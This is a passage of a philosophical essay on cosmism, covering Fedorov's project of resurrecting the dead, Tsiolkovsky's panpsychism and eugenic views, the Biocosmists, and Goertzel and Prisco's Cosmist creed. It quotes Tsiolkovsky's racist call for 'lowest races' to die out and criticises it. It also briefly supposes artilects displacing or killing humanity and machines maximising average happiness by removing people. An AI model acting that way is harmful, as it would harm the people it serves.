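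Refusing might also become harder. De Garis expects some states to make the removal of disease genes compulsory to save on medical bills, and employers or armies might similarly press people to enhance their minds. The economist Robin Hanson describes a more extreme version in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which companies copy the most productive emulated workers in vast numbers. Wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an emulation, so ordinary humans can't live by working. Hanson thinks that people who own property or shares could live very comfortably, as long as the emulations kept respecting their ownership. People with neither would depend on charity.

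Refusing a technology does not always put people in danger. The Amish reject much of modern life, and their neighbours are far richer and better armed, yet they are safe. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that they could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish could not enforce that ruling themselves, and it protects them because other Americans choose to obey it. They can also vote, hire a lawyer and understand what their neighbours are planning. A Terran among artilects would have much less protection.

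He would depend on the goodwill of minds he could neither understand nor resist, as he would if Cosmists had built them from scratch. Their memory of being human might help him, as might having had the chance to watch them change and object while they were still close to his level. Slow enhancement would therefore be the safest for him, though it is also the least able to keep up with machines.

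## Nikolai Fedorov and the duty to resurrect the dead

De Garis, his Terrans and the Cyborgists argue about how people now alive should treat minds that don't exist yet. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) cared more about the dead. The Population Reference Bureau estimated in 2022 that about 117 billion people had been born since our species began, of whom about 8 billion were alive. Fedorov thought the living had a duty to use science to bring back all the dead. He called this work the Common Task.

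Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a Russian prince, Pavel Gagarin. He taught history and geography in provincial schools, then worked for 25 years as a librarian at the Rumyantsev Museum in Moscow, now the Russian State Library. He gave away most of his salary and refused pay rises, and scholars stayed after closing time to argue with him. He disapproved of owning ideas and published almost nothing. He died in a shelter for the poor. His followers Vladimir Kozhevnikov and Nikolai Peterson then published his papers as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, in two volumes (1906 and 1913). The publisher gave the books away, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*. English readers usually read him in Elisabeth Koutaissoff and Marilyn Minto's abridged translation, *What Was Man Created For?* (Fedorov, 1990).

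### From a failed harvest to the Common Task

According to the encyclopedia article *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich*, Fedorov believed that the living die because people neglect a God-given duty to regulate nature. In 1891 drought ruined the harvest across much of Russia, and the famine and the diseases that followed killed about 400,000 people. That year Fedorov learned that experimenters were trying to make rain with explosives. The method didn't work, but it gave him the idea that armies could use their explosives against drought instead of each other.

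Fedorov thought old age was the same kind of problem as a drought. He called nature a "blind force" because it kills people without intent. People act knowingly, so they can study whatever kills them and change it. This is a good reason not to accept a cause of death just because it is natural, and doctors have since wiped out smallpox, which people once regarded as part of life. It doesn't prove that people will always succeed, since some things stay impossible however well people understand them.

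Fedorov then argued that the living are in debt to their ancestors, because they live at their ancestors' expense and have pushed them out of the world. Parents use themselves up raising children, who then take over their land and houses. Even the soil that feeds the children contains the remains of earlier generations. In Fedorov's view, a son who is satisfied with this arrangement has made himself a tool of the force that killed his father.

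Fedorov argued that gravestones, gratitude and fond memories do nothing for a dead father. He even thought it a vice to be proud of one's forefathers, because the pride benefits only the descendant. Nor, in his view, can people repay their parents by being good to their own children, because nobody can take a particular mother's place the way one citizen can take over another's job. Children owe their parents a life, so they can repay the debt only by bringing them back to life. The parents owe the same to their own parents, and so on back to the first human beings. Since all families are related if one goes back far enough, resurrecting the dead is a single task shared by everybody.

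Fedorov wanted people to settle other planets so that the resurrected would have somewhere to live. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who visited his library as a young man, later worked out how rockets might take them there. Room on Earth may be a less urgent problem than Fedorov supposed, though feeding everyone would be difficult. If 117 billion resurrected people spread evenly over all the Earth's land, including the deserts and Antarctica, there would be about 785 per square kilometre, which is more crowded than the Netherlands and less crowded than Bangladesh.

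The debt is the weakest part of this argument. People don't usually owe anything for a gift they never asked for, and nobody chose to displace his grandparents. It is also unclear where the debt would stop. Our ancestors include apes and fish, which also had to die to make room for us, but Fedorov didn't propose resurrecting fish. He could say that the debt is owed only to persons, but then being an ancestor isn't what creates it.

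Fedorov could have built a better argument from what he says about love. A doctor who can revive a woman who drowned ten minutes ago doesn't ask whether he owes her anything. If another doctor could revive her after a hundred years, it is hard to see why the delay should make her life matter less. This argument also covers strangers and people who died childless. But a duty to rescue depends on whether the rescue is possible and how much sacrifice it requires, and Fedorov would not have wanted his Common Task to depend on either.

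On either version, the people Fedorov wanted to help have a stronger claim than de Garis's unbuilt artilects, because they have lost something. The drowned woman had plans and lost them when she died. The Greek philosopher Epicurus would have objected that she no longer exists and so can't be badly off. But most people think that dying at thirty is a misfortune for the person who dies, and if they are right, restoring her life would benefit her.

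### Progress as a victory over parents

Fedorov thought progress was a disgrace, though most educated Europeans of his time believed in it. In *The Question of Fraternity*, the long work at the centre of his papers, he calls it "generational egoism" and complains that it "makes fathers and ancestors defendants" and their descendants judges. Kirill Chepurin and Alex Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, translate these passages and treat the attack on progress as the root of his whole project. Someone who believes in progress can feel that centuries of famine and forced labour were worth it because they led to him. Fedorov replied that "progress is true hell", and that the proper task is to lead its victims out.

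This is a direct objection to replacing humanity with something better. De Garis sees humanity as a stepping stone, which is how Fedorov thought each generation treated the one before. If the excellence of artilects could justify the deaths of human beings, then something better than artilects could justify the deaths of artilects. No one in this succession would count for their own sake, except perhaps a last generation that nothing surpassed, and neither writer expects to belong to it.

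Fedorov also rejected the idea that evolution gives people a duty to produce their successors. He thought believers in progress had taken this idea from nature, where the young push out the old, and mistaken it for a moral ideal. He saw evolution's reliance on replacement as the best reason for rational beings to act differently.

Fedorov opposed altruism as well as egoism, so he would also have objected to a Cosmist who offered to die along with everyone else. If one person sacrifices himself, he argued, someone else has to accept the sacrifice and live on it. He wanted people to live "with all and for all", rather than for themselves or for others.

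Fedorov's attack is less convincing against progress in general. Someone can be glad that children no longer die of diphtheria without thinking that this makes up for the children who did. Parents usually hope their children will outdo them, and few regard it as a defeat. De Garis, who thought of an artilect as his child, might say he feels the same. But parents who want a clever daughter don't agree to let her kill them. Fedorov's argument works against anyone who claims that the quality of the successors justifies the deaths of those who came before, as the Cosmist must.

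Fedorov called people "minors, half-beings" and expected them to rebuild their own bodies until they could live in any environment and make their own food from light and simple chemicals, as plants do. A Cyborgist could agree with all of this, but Fedorov would have insisted that everyone take part, including the resurrected dead.

His goal also gives Cosmists an argument that de Garis never used. If raising the dead would take an artilect's intelligence, perhaps people should build one for that reason. If artilects had a 50 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, a 4 per cent chance that they would instead resurrect the 109 billion dead would be enough to balance the risk, counting only lives.

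That calculation compares building artilects now with never attempting resurrection. Unless the traces left by the dead are fading, the dead lose nothing by waiting, so it would be better to spend a few centuries reducing the risk. Fedorov would have objected to the calculation itself, because it trades some people for others as though they were replaceable. He would also have disliked leaving resurrection to a machine, because he thought humanity would mature by doing the work itself.

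### How he thought it would be done

Russian has two words for resurrection. The philosopher Dobieszewski explains that *voskresenie* is what happened to Christ, which people can neither understand nor imitate, while *voskreshenie* means raising someone else, as Christ raised Lazarus. Medzibrodszky, in a thesis on Fedorov, translates them as passive and active resurrection. Fedorov believed that Christianity commanded the active kind. God could raise the dead without human help, but he would then save only the elect and punish everyone else forever. Fedorov wrote that he believed this literally. He thought that if people united to do the work, everyone would be saved, so he took the prophecies of the Last Judgment as a warning that people could still act on.

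Fedorov's first idea was to collect the scattered particles of the dead and put them back together. This would require knowledge and control of all the atoms in the world. Some of the dust might have left the Earth, which gave him another reason to go into space. He also supposed that bodies send out some kind of waves, or "radial images", which might preserve a person's form after death. His other idea was that sons and daughters would restore their parents, using what they had inherited from them, and the parents would then restore the grandparents, and so on back through the family.

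Neither idea could recover enough information. Light carries images of people away from the Earth, but the light that left Moscow in 1903 is now more than 120 light years away, and no ship could overtake it. Heredity is slightly more promising, because a child carries half of each parent's genes, and three children together carry on average seven-eighths of each parent's. But identical twins have the same genes and are different people, so even a perfect copy of a father's genes would only produce a twin born much later, with none of his memories. The neuroscientists who thought a dead person's memories might be recovered were thinking of carefully preserved brains, and Fedorov's ancestors had been in the ground for centuries.

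Fedorov was more practical about how to organise the search. He wanted to move the centre of social life from the city to the cemetery, and to build the school, the museum and the observatory there. Children would learn among their ancestors' graves, and everyone, including peasants, would take part in research, because he thought the division between the learned and the unlearned did more harm than the division between rich and poor. He said nobody had yet properly studied death.

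The plan would also end childbirth. Fedorov regarded sexual love as the force by which nature makes people replace their parents, and he wanted them to spend that energy on bringing their parents back. This follows from his premise that it is wrong for the young to push out the old. But he gives no weight to the possible people who would then never be born, whereas de Garis, with his talk of "deicide", gives possible beings too much.

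### Whether the same person would come back

Suppose that scientists could find every atom of a woman who died in 1850 and put each one back where it was. Some of those atoms have since passed through the soil into plants and then into other people, who would need the same atoms for their own resurrection. Christian writers have worried about this problem since Augustine, who wondered what would happen to a man eaten by cannibals. A modern chemist can reply that any carbon atom will do as well as another. That solves the shortage, but it implies that only the arrangement of the woman's atoms matters. Scientists could make the same arrangement twice, and the two women would both remember her wedding, but they couldn't both be her.

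The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave a good example of the difficulty in 1978. In it, monks claim to own a manuscript in Augustine's own handwriting. They admit it burned in 457, but say that God re-created it perfectly in 458. Van Inwagen thought that even God couldn't have made the same manuscript again, since Augustine's hand never touched the new one. He thought the same would hold for a person whose body had really been destroyed.

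Parfit's account of survival offers a way round this. If what matters is psychological connection, whatever causes it, a copy with the dead woman's memories and character would give her everything that matters in survival, even if we hesitated to call it her. Someone who accepts gradual uploading might still have doubts here, because nothing connects the woman to her copy in the years between her death and the copy's creation. Parfit would say that the gap doesn't matter. A patient whose brain activity stops during deep-cooled heart surgery also has a gap, although he keeps the same brain.

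Parfit's answer creates a problem for Fedorov, whose argument depends on the claim that a mother is irreplaceable. If a perfect copy is good enough, then in one sense she can be replaced, but if it isn't, a son who makes one hasn't fulfilled his duty. Fedorov could say that the copy is good enough because it has her memories and loves the same people, and that a son can't replace her with just any good woman. A Fedorovian might be satisfied with that if there were only ever one copy, but he would have to rely on scientists to make sure of it.

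### Consent, and the claims of the living

The dead cannot agree to be resurrected. Some killed themselves, and others who died content in old age or expecting heaven might be appalled to be brought back. Doctors assume that an unconscious patient would want to live, and the same assumption seems reasonable for most of the dead. Acting on it would be fair as long as the resurrected could choose to die again. Fedorov doesn't provide for that choice. He describes the Common Task as the duty of everyone without exception, and he aims to abolish death, so someone who had wanted to die would be worse off than before.

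The philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, the best-known religious thinker in Russia at the time, read Fedorov's manuscript and wrote to him in January 1882 that he accepted the project unconditionally and regarded Fedorov as his teacher and spiritual father. In a later letter he had doubts, writing that raising people who were still eager to devour one another would restore mankind "at the stage of cannibalism", which was neither possible nor desirable. He thought people first had to become fit for eternal life.

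Solovyov is right that resurrection alone would solve nothing. A murderer and his victim would both return, and they might quarrel forever. Fedorov replied that the work of resurrection would change people. He thought people fight because nature makes them compete, and that once they had learned to cooperate well enough to raise the dead, they would have little left to fight about. That might be true of those who did the work, but it's less clear why it would improve someone like Genghis Khan, who would return only after it was finished.

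Fyodor Dostoevsky had come across the idea earlier, when Peterson sent him an account of it without naming Fedorov. In March 1878 Dostoevsky answered that he had read it as if the thoughts were his own. He noticed that fulfilling the duty would end childbearing, and he asked whether the unnamed thinker meant a literal, bodily resurrection, because he and Solovyov believed in one. Leo Tolstoy also admired Fedorov, although he was less interested in the plan. By one account he described it to the Moscow Psychological Society, and the members laughed and asked where everybody would fit. Fedorov criticised Tolstoy for wanting people to return to the land while forgetting the dead who were buried in it.

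Most modern readers are troubled by the objection that resurrecting the dead would take effort away from the living. There are nearly fourteen dead people for each one alive, so if everybody's claim counted equally, the living would get about 7 per cent of the world's effort. Fedorov denied this conflict. He held that preventing famine and disease was the first stage of the Common Task, and that the knowledge needed to stop people dying would also bring back the dead. He also thought it useless to attack poverty by itself, because "as long as there is death, there is likewise poverty".

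Fedorov was wrong about poverty. Since 1990 the share of the world's people in extreme poverty has fallen from over a third to about a tenth, without the dead being resurrected. His claim that helping the living never conflicts with resurrecting the dead is also too convenient, since work on vaccines helps the living but does nothing to find the atoms of people who died centuries ago. Someone who accepts both duties could still put the living first for as long as they need help, because a hungry child needs food this week, whereas a man who has been dead for six centuries would not notice waiting another century.

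Some Christians thought Fedorov's project was impious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his harshest critics were believers such as the theologian Georges Florovsky, and that some materialists were kinder. Florovsky complained that Fedorov treated death as a technical fault and left hardly any place for sin or grace. Fedorov would have pointed to the Gospel of John, where Christ promises that his followers will do greater works than his.

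### Technological resurrection after Fedorov

Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist by training, calls Fedorov's plan "technological resurrection" and has built much of his own cosmism around it. In *Tales of the Turing Church* (Prisco, 2020), he says that the idea of reassembling atoms reflects nineteenth-century physics and seems naive today. He expects his own ideas to look just as naive to later scientists. He hopes those scientists will scan "the fabric of spacetime" to find the dead, perhaps using quantum effects, and copy them into the future. He thinks this may take thousands of years but isn't worried, because no time will seem to pass for the dead.

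If scientists could read the past exactly, they would no longer need graves or radial images. No known physics allows this. Quantum entanglement, which Prisco mentions, links the behaviour of distant particles but can't carry a message. Prisco also cites the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued in 1994 that in the last moments of a collapsing universe, computers could simulate every life ever lived. Four years later astronomers found that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, which makes a collapse look unlikely.

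Copying from the past also makes the identity problem easier to see. If scientists copy a man as he was at thirty, but he really lived to eighty, the copy can't be the same man, because the original went on living for fifty years after the moment of copying. Copying him on his deathbed avoids this, but he may have had dementia by then, and his family would want him back as he was before. Prisco contrasts Fedorov's view of resurrection as restoration with that of the Biocosmist poet Alexander Svyatogor, who saw it as re-creation with improvements. Each improvement, though attractive, makes it less certain that the resurrected person is the one who died.

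Prisco adopted Fedorov's method without his hatred of progress. In an interview in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (Prisco and Kazlev, 2024), he agrees with the British scientist James Lovelock that digital minds will leave people behind, and says that giving life to a superior species is "a beautiful destiny". He adds that these "mind children" will take us with them. Only this last claim would have mattered to Fedorov, and Prisco gives little reason to believe it beyond his expectation that the machines will include parts copied from human minds.

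Fedorov also has religious admirers in America. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection* reprints passages of the 1990 translation in which he calls religion a universal prayer for the return of life to the dead. Latter-day Saints already perform baptisms for their ancestors, so his idea that the living have work to do for the dead is less strange to them than to most Christians.

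### What scholars make of him

Michael Hagemeister's *Nikolaj Fedorov*, written in German, traces Fedorov's life, work and influence. Hagemeister later wrote about how Russians revived cosmism as a national tradition after the Soviet collapse. Sarah J. Young and George Young have introduced Fedorov in English. *Russian Thought lecture 9* (Sarah J. Young, 2013) places him at the peak of Russian utopian thinking. George Young, who spent decades on the subject, finds Fedorov's ideas "hugely fascinating" in *Russian Cosmists* (2012) but wouldn't ask his friends to drop everything and live by them. He warns readers that some people would call the cosmists kooky.

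The art critic Boris Groys takes Fedorov more seriously as a political thinker. He starts from Michel Foucault's remark that modern states try to make their people live but also let them die. Fedorov wanted a state that would let nobody die and would bring back those who already had. Groys sees the museum as the model for this. Industry throws away old things when it has made better ones, but museums keep and repair them, and Fedorov wanted to treat people the same way. The comparison explains well why Fedorov, a librarian who hated progress, was so keen on technology.

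It also shows what is worrying about the project, since the objects in a museum have no say. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov goes further and presents Fedorov partly as a precursor of Stalinism, because he wanted to transform human life by force of an idea. Chepurin and Dubilet reject both readings. They argue that the politics Foucault described always favours the living, whereas Fedorov begins with the dead. They place him closer to Karl Marx, who late in life thought that the Russian village commune might lead straight to communism, and they describe the Common Task as a communism that includes the dead.

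Chepurin and Dubilet are right about whom Fedorov wanted to help. They are also right that he didn't mean to use force, since he wrote that a society which needs "surveillance, coercion, and punishment" hasn't grown up. But Fedorov revered the tsar, whom he saw as standing in the place of the dead fathers, and he hoped to carry out the Common Task through universal military service. A plan in which everyone must take part, and which no one may leave even by dying, would give great power to whoever ran it, whatever Fedorov intended.

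For *The Future of Immortality* (2019), the anthropologist Anya Bernstein did fieldwork in Moscow among people who have tried to act on such hopes. They were religious followers of Fedorov, transhumanists, and the customers and staff of a company that freezes the dead. The company preserves people who paid for it or whose relatives did, whereas Fedorov wanted to resurrect the dead without charge, starting with everyone's parents.

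## Tsiolkovsky and the Biocosmists on settling space

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) shared Fedorov's hope that people would settle other planets, but he wanted them to go so that nothing in the universe would suffer. He was nearly deaf and taught physics and mathematics at a school in the provincial town of Kaluga. In 1903 he showed mathematically that liquid-fuel rockets could carry people into space. Air & Space Magazine's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky Slept Here* reports that he did the work that made him famous before 1917, although Soviet schools later taught that the Revolution had given him a second creative birth.

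Tsiolkovsky wrote far more about philosophy than about rockets. Siddiqi counts 68 philosophical works that Tsiolkovsky published in his lifetime, many of them pamphlets he paid for himself. The fullest is *The Monism of the Universe* (1925). Tsiolkovsky thought highly of these works. *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* (Hagemeister, 2012) describes how he compared himself with Jesus, whom he called the "Teacher from Galilee".

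### The interests of an atom

Tsiolkovsky starts from the claim that all matter feels. In *Theorems of Life* (Tsiolkovsky, 2015), an addendum to *Monism* that he wrote between 1928 and 1930, he goes from humans through fish, insects and bacteria to the chemical elements, looking for the point where feeling stops. He finds none and concludes that it never does. He also points out that dead matter becomes living flesh whenever an animal eats, which he takes to mean that the matter was always alive at its core.

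Tsiolkovsky holds that an atom has very simple feelings and no memory or reason. He compares it to a gramophone record, which is silent until something makes it move and can then sing or bark. In a stone an atom feels practically nothing, but in a brain it shares whatever the animal feels. Bodies constantly lose atoms and take in new ones, so each atom passes through a great many lives. He also compares the atom to a traveller who crosses an endless desert half asleep and occasionally stays at a hotel, which may be good or terrible. The atom doesn't notice the time between lives, even if it lasts billions of years, so its lives seem to follow one another without a break.

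In *Citizens of the Universe* (1933), Tsiolkovsky calls the atom the immortal citizen of space. By "atom" he means a truly indivisible particle, which he admits nobody has found. Over infinite time it will live in every kind of body, so it has an interest in how good those bodies are. If anything anywhere suffers, no atom can count on escaping the same fate. He concludes in *The Will of the Universe* (1928) that reason requires a universe with nothing imperfect in it.

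Tsiolkovsky's argument is an ingenious way to get from self-interest to concern for everything that feels. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that people judge a society fairly if they imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in it. Tsiolkovsky believed that our atoms really will be part of everyone, including the animals, so his argument doesn't depend on imagining it.

He then argues that other beings have already done most of the settling. He estimates that the known universe contains at least a million billion planets fit for intelligent life, some of them billions of years older than the Earth. He reasons that if people already dream of space travel, the inhabitants of those planets must have mastered it long ago. In the title essay of *The Cosmic Philosophy* (Tsiolkovsky, 2024), which he wrote four months before he died, these beings visit planets where life is still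 primitive, destroy it "as much as possible without suffering", and settle their own kind there. He had earlier compared them to a gardener who pulls up weeds and plants vegetables.

Tsiolkovsky considers whether this is cruel and answers that the animals would otherwise have torn each other apart for millions of years, whereas the higher beings end it in a few years or even days. After clearing the planets, they presumably have to settle them, because new animals might evolve there and suffer too. That is a good reason to guard planets but a poor one to fill them. An atom doesn't notice how long it waits between lives, so a universe with a few happy inhabitants would serve it as well as a crowded one.

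### Why the Earth was spared

Animals and people still suffer on Earth, so Tsiolkovsky has to explain why the higher beings haven't cleared the planet. He says that perfect populations sometimes decline and need fresh stock, so the higher beings leave alone a few planets that promise unusually good results. He also thinks that people are too ignorant to meet visitors from space without starting a fanatical religion. In this account, published in 1928, he supposes that the visitors could have stopped the First World War, but that only suffering on that scale could teach people to hate war.

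Tsiolkovsky's explanation is too convenient. He says that suffering is almost absent from the universe and that Earth, the only inhabited planet anyone has examined, is an exception.

Tsiolkovsky expected humanity to improve for billions of years, until nothing as imperfect as today's plants, animals and people remained on Earth. Hagemeister shows that he thought people would do this by selecting the fittest and breeding from them by artificial fertilisation, or even without fathers, because he found sexual reproduction humiliating. Siddiqi describes the result as a new species that could live in open space on solar energy.

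Writers on Tsiolkovsky often add that he expected humanity to become immortal radiation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Hagemeister's source for the phrase "radiant humanity" is a record of conversations by Alexander Chizhevsky, a younger friend. The record was first published in 1977, 42 years after Tsiolkovsky died, and the version printed in 1999 differs substantially. In *The Cosmic Philosophy* Tsiolkovsky allows that human matter might one day form beings of some thinner substance, which he calls spirits, but he thinks it infinitely more probable that the matter will form ordinary bodies again.

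### How close this comes to Cosmism

Tsiolkovsky agrees with de Garis that greater beings may take the place of lesser ones. He could not reasonably object if higher beings decided that letting life develop on Earth had been a mistake and removed it. Like the Cosmists, he also treats present-day people as an early stage of something better.

De Garis's "big picture" argument dismisses people because they are small, short-lived and stupid, whereas Tsiolkovsky bases his ethics on the feelings of individual atoms. He values intelligence because he thinks it will abolish suffering. He also thinks the capacity for both joy and sorrow grows with the nervous system, so a vast and miserable mind would be the worst place in the universe for an atom to be.

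Tsiolkovsky also wrote a little about machines. In *Theorems of Life* he argues that an animal combines chemistry, which produces feeling, with a mechanism that makes the feeling known. A calculating machine has the mechanism without the chemistry, so he thinks there is hardly any life in it. By this standard, replacing people with electronic artilects would replace living beings with nearly lifeless ones. Tsiolkovsky gives little reason to think that feeling needs chemistry, and a Cosmist could disagree.

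The successors also have a different origin. Tsiolkovsky's higher beings on Earth will be our descendants. Humanity could in principle give way to them as each generation gives way to the next, without anyone being killed, though he didn't stick to that idea.

### Whom he would remove

In an essay finished in 1918 and quoted by Siddiqi, Tsiolkovsky says he wouldn't want to live the life of the "lowest races", among whom he counts Africans and Indians. Because his atoms might have to live it, he concludes that the good of every atom, "even the atom of a Papuan", requires those races to die out. In a 1928 booklet, he calls for a battle against the procreation of "defective people and animals". This suggests that on Earth he was thinking at least partly of preventing births. On other planets, he plainly means killing. Hagemeister reads him as saying that man's task is to eliminate all animals,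 most plants, and people with physical or moral defects.

Tsiolkovsky had no evidence that Papuans lived worse lives than schoolteachers in Kaluga. His racism affects only which people he would remove. The deeper fault is that, for an atom, it makes no difference whether a miserable person becomes happy or disappears. Suppose three people's lives score 4, 6 and 8, an average of 6. Raising the worst life to 6 brings the average to about 6.7, but removing that person brings it to 7, and removing the next as well brings it to 8. Bill Hibbard saw the same danger in machines that maximise average happiness. Harsanyi's test avoids this danger as long as the same people exist in every society being compared, but Tsiolkovsky lets the higher beings decide who exists.

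Tsiolkovsky's view also implies that death does not harm the person who dies. He calls death an illusion, since the atoms of anyone who dies will sooner or later wake up in a perfect body. He contrasts this "scientific immortality" with that of the theosophists, for whom a pig remains a pig and a thief remains a thief. But if he is right, a painless murder benefits the victim. In 1935 he admitted that the men who start imperialist wars would get the same blissful afterlife as Galileo and Gauss. He found this unpleasant and wondered whether there might be retribution after death, because believing in it would be so useful, but he conceded that there was no scientific support for it.

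Part of Tsiolkovsky's case deserves respect. He was a vegetarian who asked whether wild animals have good lives, a question most people troubled by factory farms never ask. In 2010 the American philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that if people could let predatory species die out without causing worse harm, there would be a reason to do it. But McMahan wanted to protect the prey, while Tsiolkovsky's higher beings would remove both predators and prey.

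### Whether atoms feel anything

All this rests on panpsychism, the view that all matter has some kind of awareness. Tsiolkovsky apparently took it from the German scientists Ernst Haeckel and Gustav Fechner. Some philosophers still defend it, mainly because nobody has explained how matter that feels nothing could produce a creature that feels. The view isn't absurd, but his arguments for it are bad. His list could pass from things that feel to things that don't without a sharp boundary, just as a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. And a thinking animal may be made of matter that feels nothing, since a house has rooms although none of its bricks do.

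Even if atoms do feel, Tsiolkovsky needs them to feel what the whole animal feels. The American psychologist William James explained in 1890 why this doesn't follow. If twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, none of them is thinking of the whole sentence, however close together they stand. Similarly, an atom in the brain of a man with toothache, which Tsiolkovsky himself compares to a brick in a building, may not feel the toothache.

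If the atoms don't share the animal's life, only animals and people themselves can suffer, and a person who dies does lose something. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky read Tsiolkovsky's pamphlets avidly and wrote to him in 1932. According to Hagemeister, he objected that the immortality of matter would not satisfy anyone who wanted to go on living as himself. Zabolotsky hoped for a gentler end to the conflict between people and animals, in which they would be reconciled.

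Tsiolkovsky would have replied that the self is an illusion. He says the atoms that now fear death will have left the body within months, so they will not be there when it dies. But this argument proves too much, because it would also mean that nobody has any more reason to worry about his own toothache next year than about a stranger's.

### The Biocosmists

Hagemeister notes that Tsiolkovsky called himself a "biocosmist", but the group that took this name wanted individual people to live forever. They were anarchists, mostly artists and poets, who came together around 1920, led by Alexander Svyatogor (real name Agienko). They opposed death and gravity as restrictions on freedom. In 1922 they announced that the real human rights were the right to exist, which for them included immortality and resurrection, and the right to move freely through space. They dismissed the rights that the French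 revolutionaries had declared in 1789.

According to Siddiqi, the Biocosmists published two journals, *Biocosmist* and *Immortality*, and filled them largely with poems against death. When Lenin died in 1924, they announced that they would start a programme to resurrect him.

A right normally gives somebody else a duty. Everyone can respect a person's right not to be killed, but nobody can yet respect a right never to die, so the Biocosmists were in effect demanding that society work on the problem. Still, treating immortality as a right has two advantages. People can decline to use a right, whereas Fedorov made immortality a duty, which leaves no way out for somebody who wants to die. And if each person has a right to exist, nobody may eliminate that person to make room for a better successor. Despite their enthusiasm for the universe, the Biocosmists agree with the Terrans on that point.

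At first the Soviet authorities tolerated them, and the government newspaper *Izvestiia* printed their declarations. The group soon fell apart, and Stalin's police later arrested its leading members. Alexander Yaroslavsky, a poet who had led a breakaway group in Petrograd, was sent to the Solovki prison camp, where the authorities shot him in 1930 for planning to escape. The police arrested Svyatogor in 1937 and sent him to a labour camp, and nothing certain is known of him after that.

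### Whether cosmism sent Gagarin into space

Some popular writers credit the Soviet space programme to cosmism. The film-maker George Carey, for example, claimed in 2011 that Fedorov had set the Russians on course for Yuri Gagarin's flight, the first human spaceflight. The story usually relies on a friendship between Fedorov and the young Tsiolkovsky. Siddiqi, who had helped Carey with his film, checked Tsiolkovsky's pencilled notes for his autobiography. In the version published in 1939, Tsiolkovsky "met" Fedorov at the library, but in the notes he only "noticed" him. Siddiqi found no evidence that they ever discussed space.

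Hagemeister claims, more carefully, that Tsiolkovsky's rocket designs "emanated from" his own cosmic philosophy and that space travel was a means to "eternal bliss". The publication dates count against this, because Tsiolkovsky published his rocket mathematics in 1903 and his first philosophical pamphlet in 1914. He also credited Jules Verne's novels with giving him the idea of space travel. But he was already predicting in his 1911 rocket article that humanity would achieve immortality, and he may have believed this for years before he printed it. Probably the novels made him want to fly, and the philosophy gave him a reason to think spaceflight mattered.

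Hardly anyone else seems to have shared that reason. Siddiqi found no published comment on the philosophical pamphlets in the Soviet press of the 1920s and 1930s. Sergei Korolev, who led the building of Sputnik, and Valentin Glushko, who designed Gagarin's engines, learned about space from the popular science writer Yakov Perelman. Perelman's biography of Tsiolkovsky left out his ideas about happy atoms. Engineers could hardly have admitted to mysticism under Stalin, but in the 1990s they were free to, and many wrote harshly about Stalin and Marxism. Siddiqi says not one of hundreds of memoirs from that decade hints at a mystical motive.

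*Imagining the Cosmos* (Siddiqi, 2008) gave cosmism a larger role, tracing early Russian enthusiasm for space to two sources, technological utopianism and the occult tradition of cosmism. That article is about the 1920s space craze, with its films, exhibitions and amateur societies, whereas Siddiqi's later argument is mainly about the people who built the rockets. Hagemeister is explaining Tsiolkovsky's motives, so he and Siddiqi disagree less than their titles suggest.

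Cosmism could still have influenced spaceflight indirectly if Tsiolkovsky's philosophy kept him working on the equations that later engineers admired. But Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Germany worked out the principles of rocket flight independently, so others would have reached the same results without him. The Soviet government paid for Korolev's rocket because it needed a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and Korolev used that missile to launch Sputnik.

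## The cosmism of Ben Goertzel and Giulio Prisco

Ben Goertzel agrees with Tsiolkovsky that everything has some form of awareness, and with de Garis that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people. He knew de Garis's argument first-hand, having co-edited the volume that included de Garis's paper on the artilect war, the proceedings of the 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a human mind.

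Two years later, Goertzel (2010) set out his own cosmism in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, describing it as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. He says he chose the name for lack of a better one and avoided "transhumanism" because the word puts the focus on humanity. He calls the older uses of "cosmism" broadly harmonious with his. He relies on Wikipedia for both Tsiolkovsky and de Garis, and the passages he quotes leave out Tsiolkovsky's wish to eliminate miserable creatures and the war that de Garis expected. The C in TESCREAL, an acronym critics coined for a bundle of futurist movements, refers to Goertzel's version of cosmism.

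### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

The book opens with a creed. Giulio Prisco drafted it for the mailing list of a futurist group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited and extended it. In brief, the ten convictions are:

1. Humans will merge with technology. Some will remain human, with far more options, and others will become new kinds of intelligence.
2. We will build sentient AI and learn to upload minds, and some uploaded people will merge with each other and with AIs.
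3. We will travel to the stars, and meet and merge with other species.
4. We will create virtual worlds in which sentient beings can live.
5. We will learn to engineer space and time.
6. Science will deliver most of what religions promise, including the resurrection of the dead.
7. Intelligent life will come to steer the evolution of the cosmos.
8. Technology will greatly reduce scarcity, and new systems of self-regulation will stop the creation of minds from exhausting the universe's resources.
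9. New ethical systems will spread joy, growth and freedom.
10. These changes will greatly improve the experience of humans and of their successors.

Prisco explained that "will" in these convictions expresses an intention, "we want to do this", rather than a forecast. That avoids one of de Garis's difficulties, since nobody can have a duty to bring about the inevitable. But a sensible person who intends something also has some idea of what would make him give it up, and the list contains no such conditions. The only danger it mentions is overcrowding, in the eighth conviction. The first includes a promise that some people will stay human, but no explanation of what would protect them from the others.

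Prisco resigned from the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2008 because he found it too moderate. He wrote in *Book Review* (Prisco, 2010) that there was not one word in Goertzel's book with which he disagreed, but he went further than Goertzel on religion. Goertzel insists that cosmism is not a religion, though it could provide some of a religion's benefits. Prisco proposed it as a "meta-religion", a loose framework that people could combine with an existing faith.

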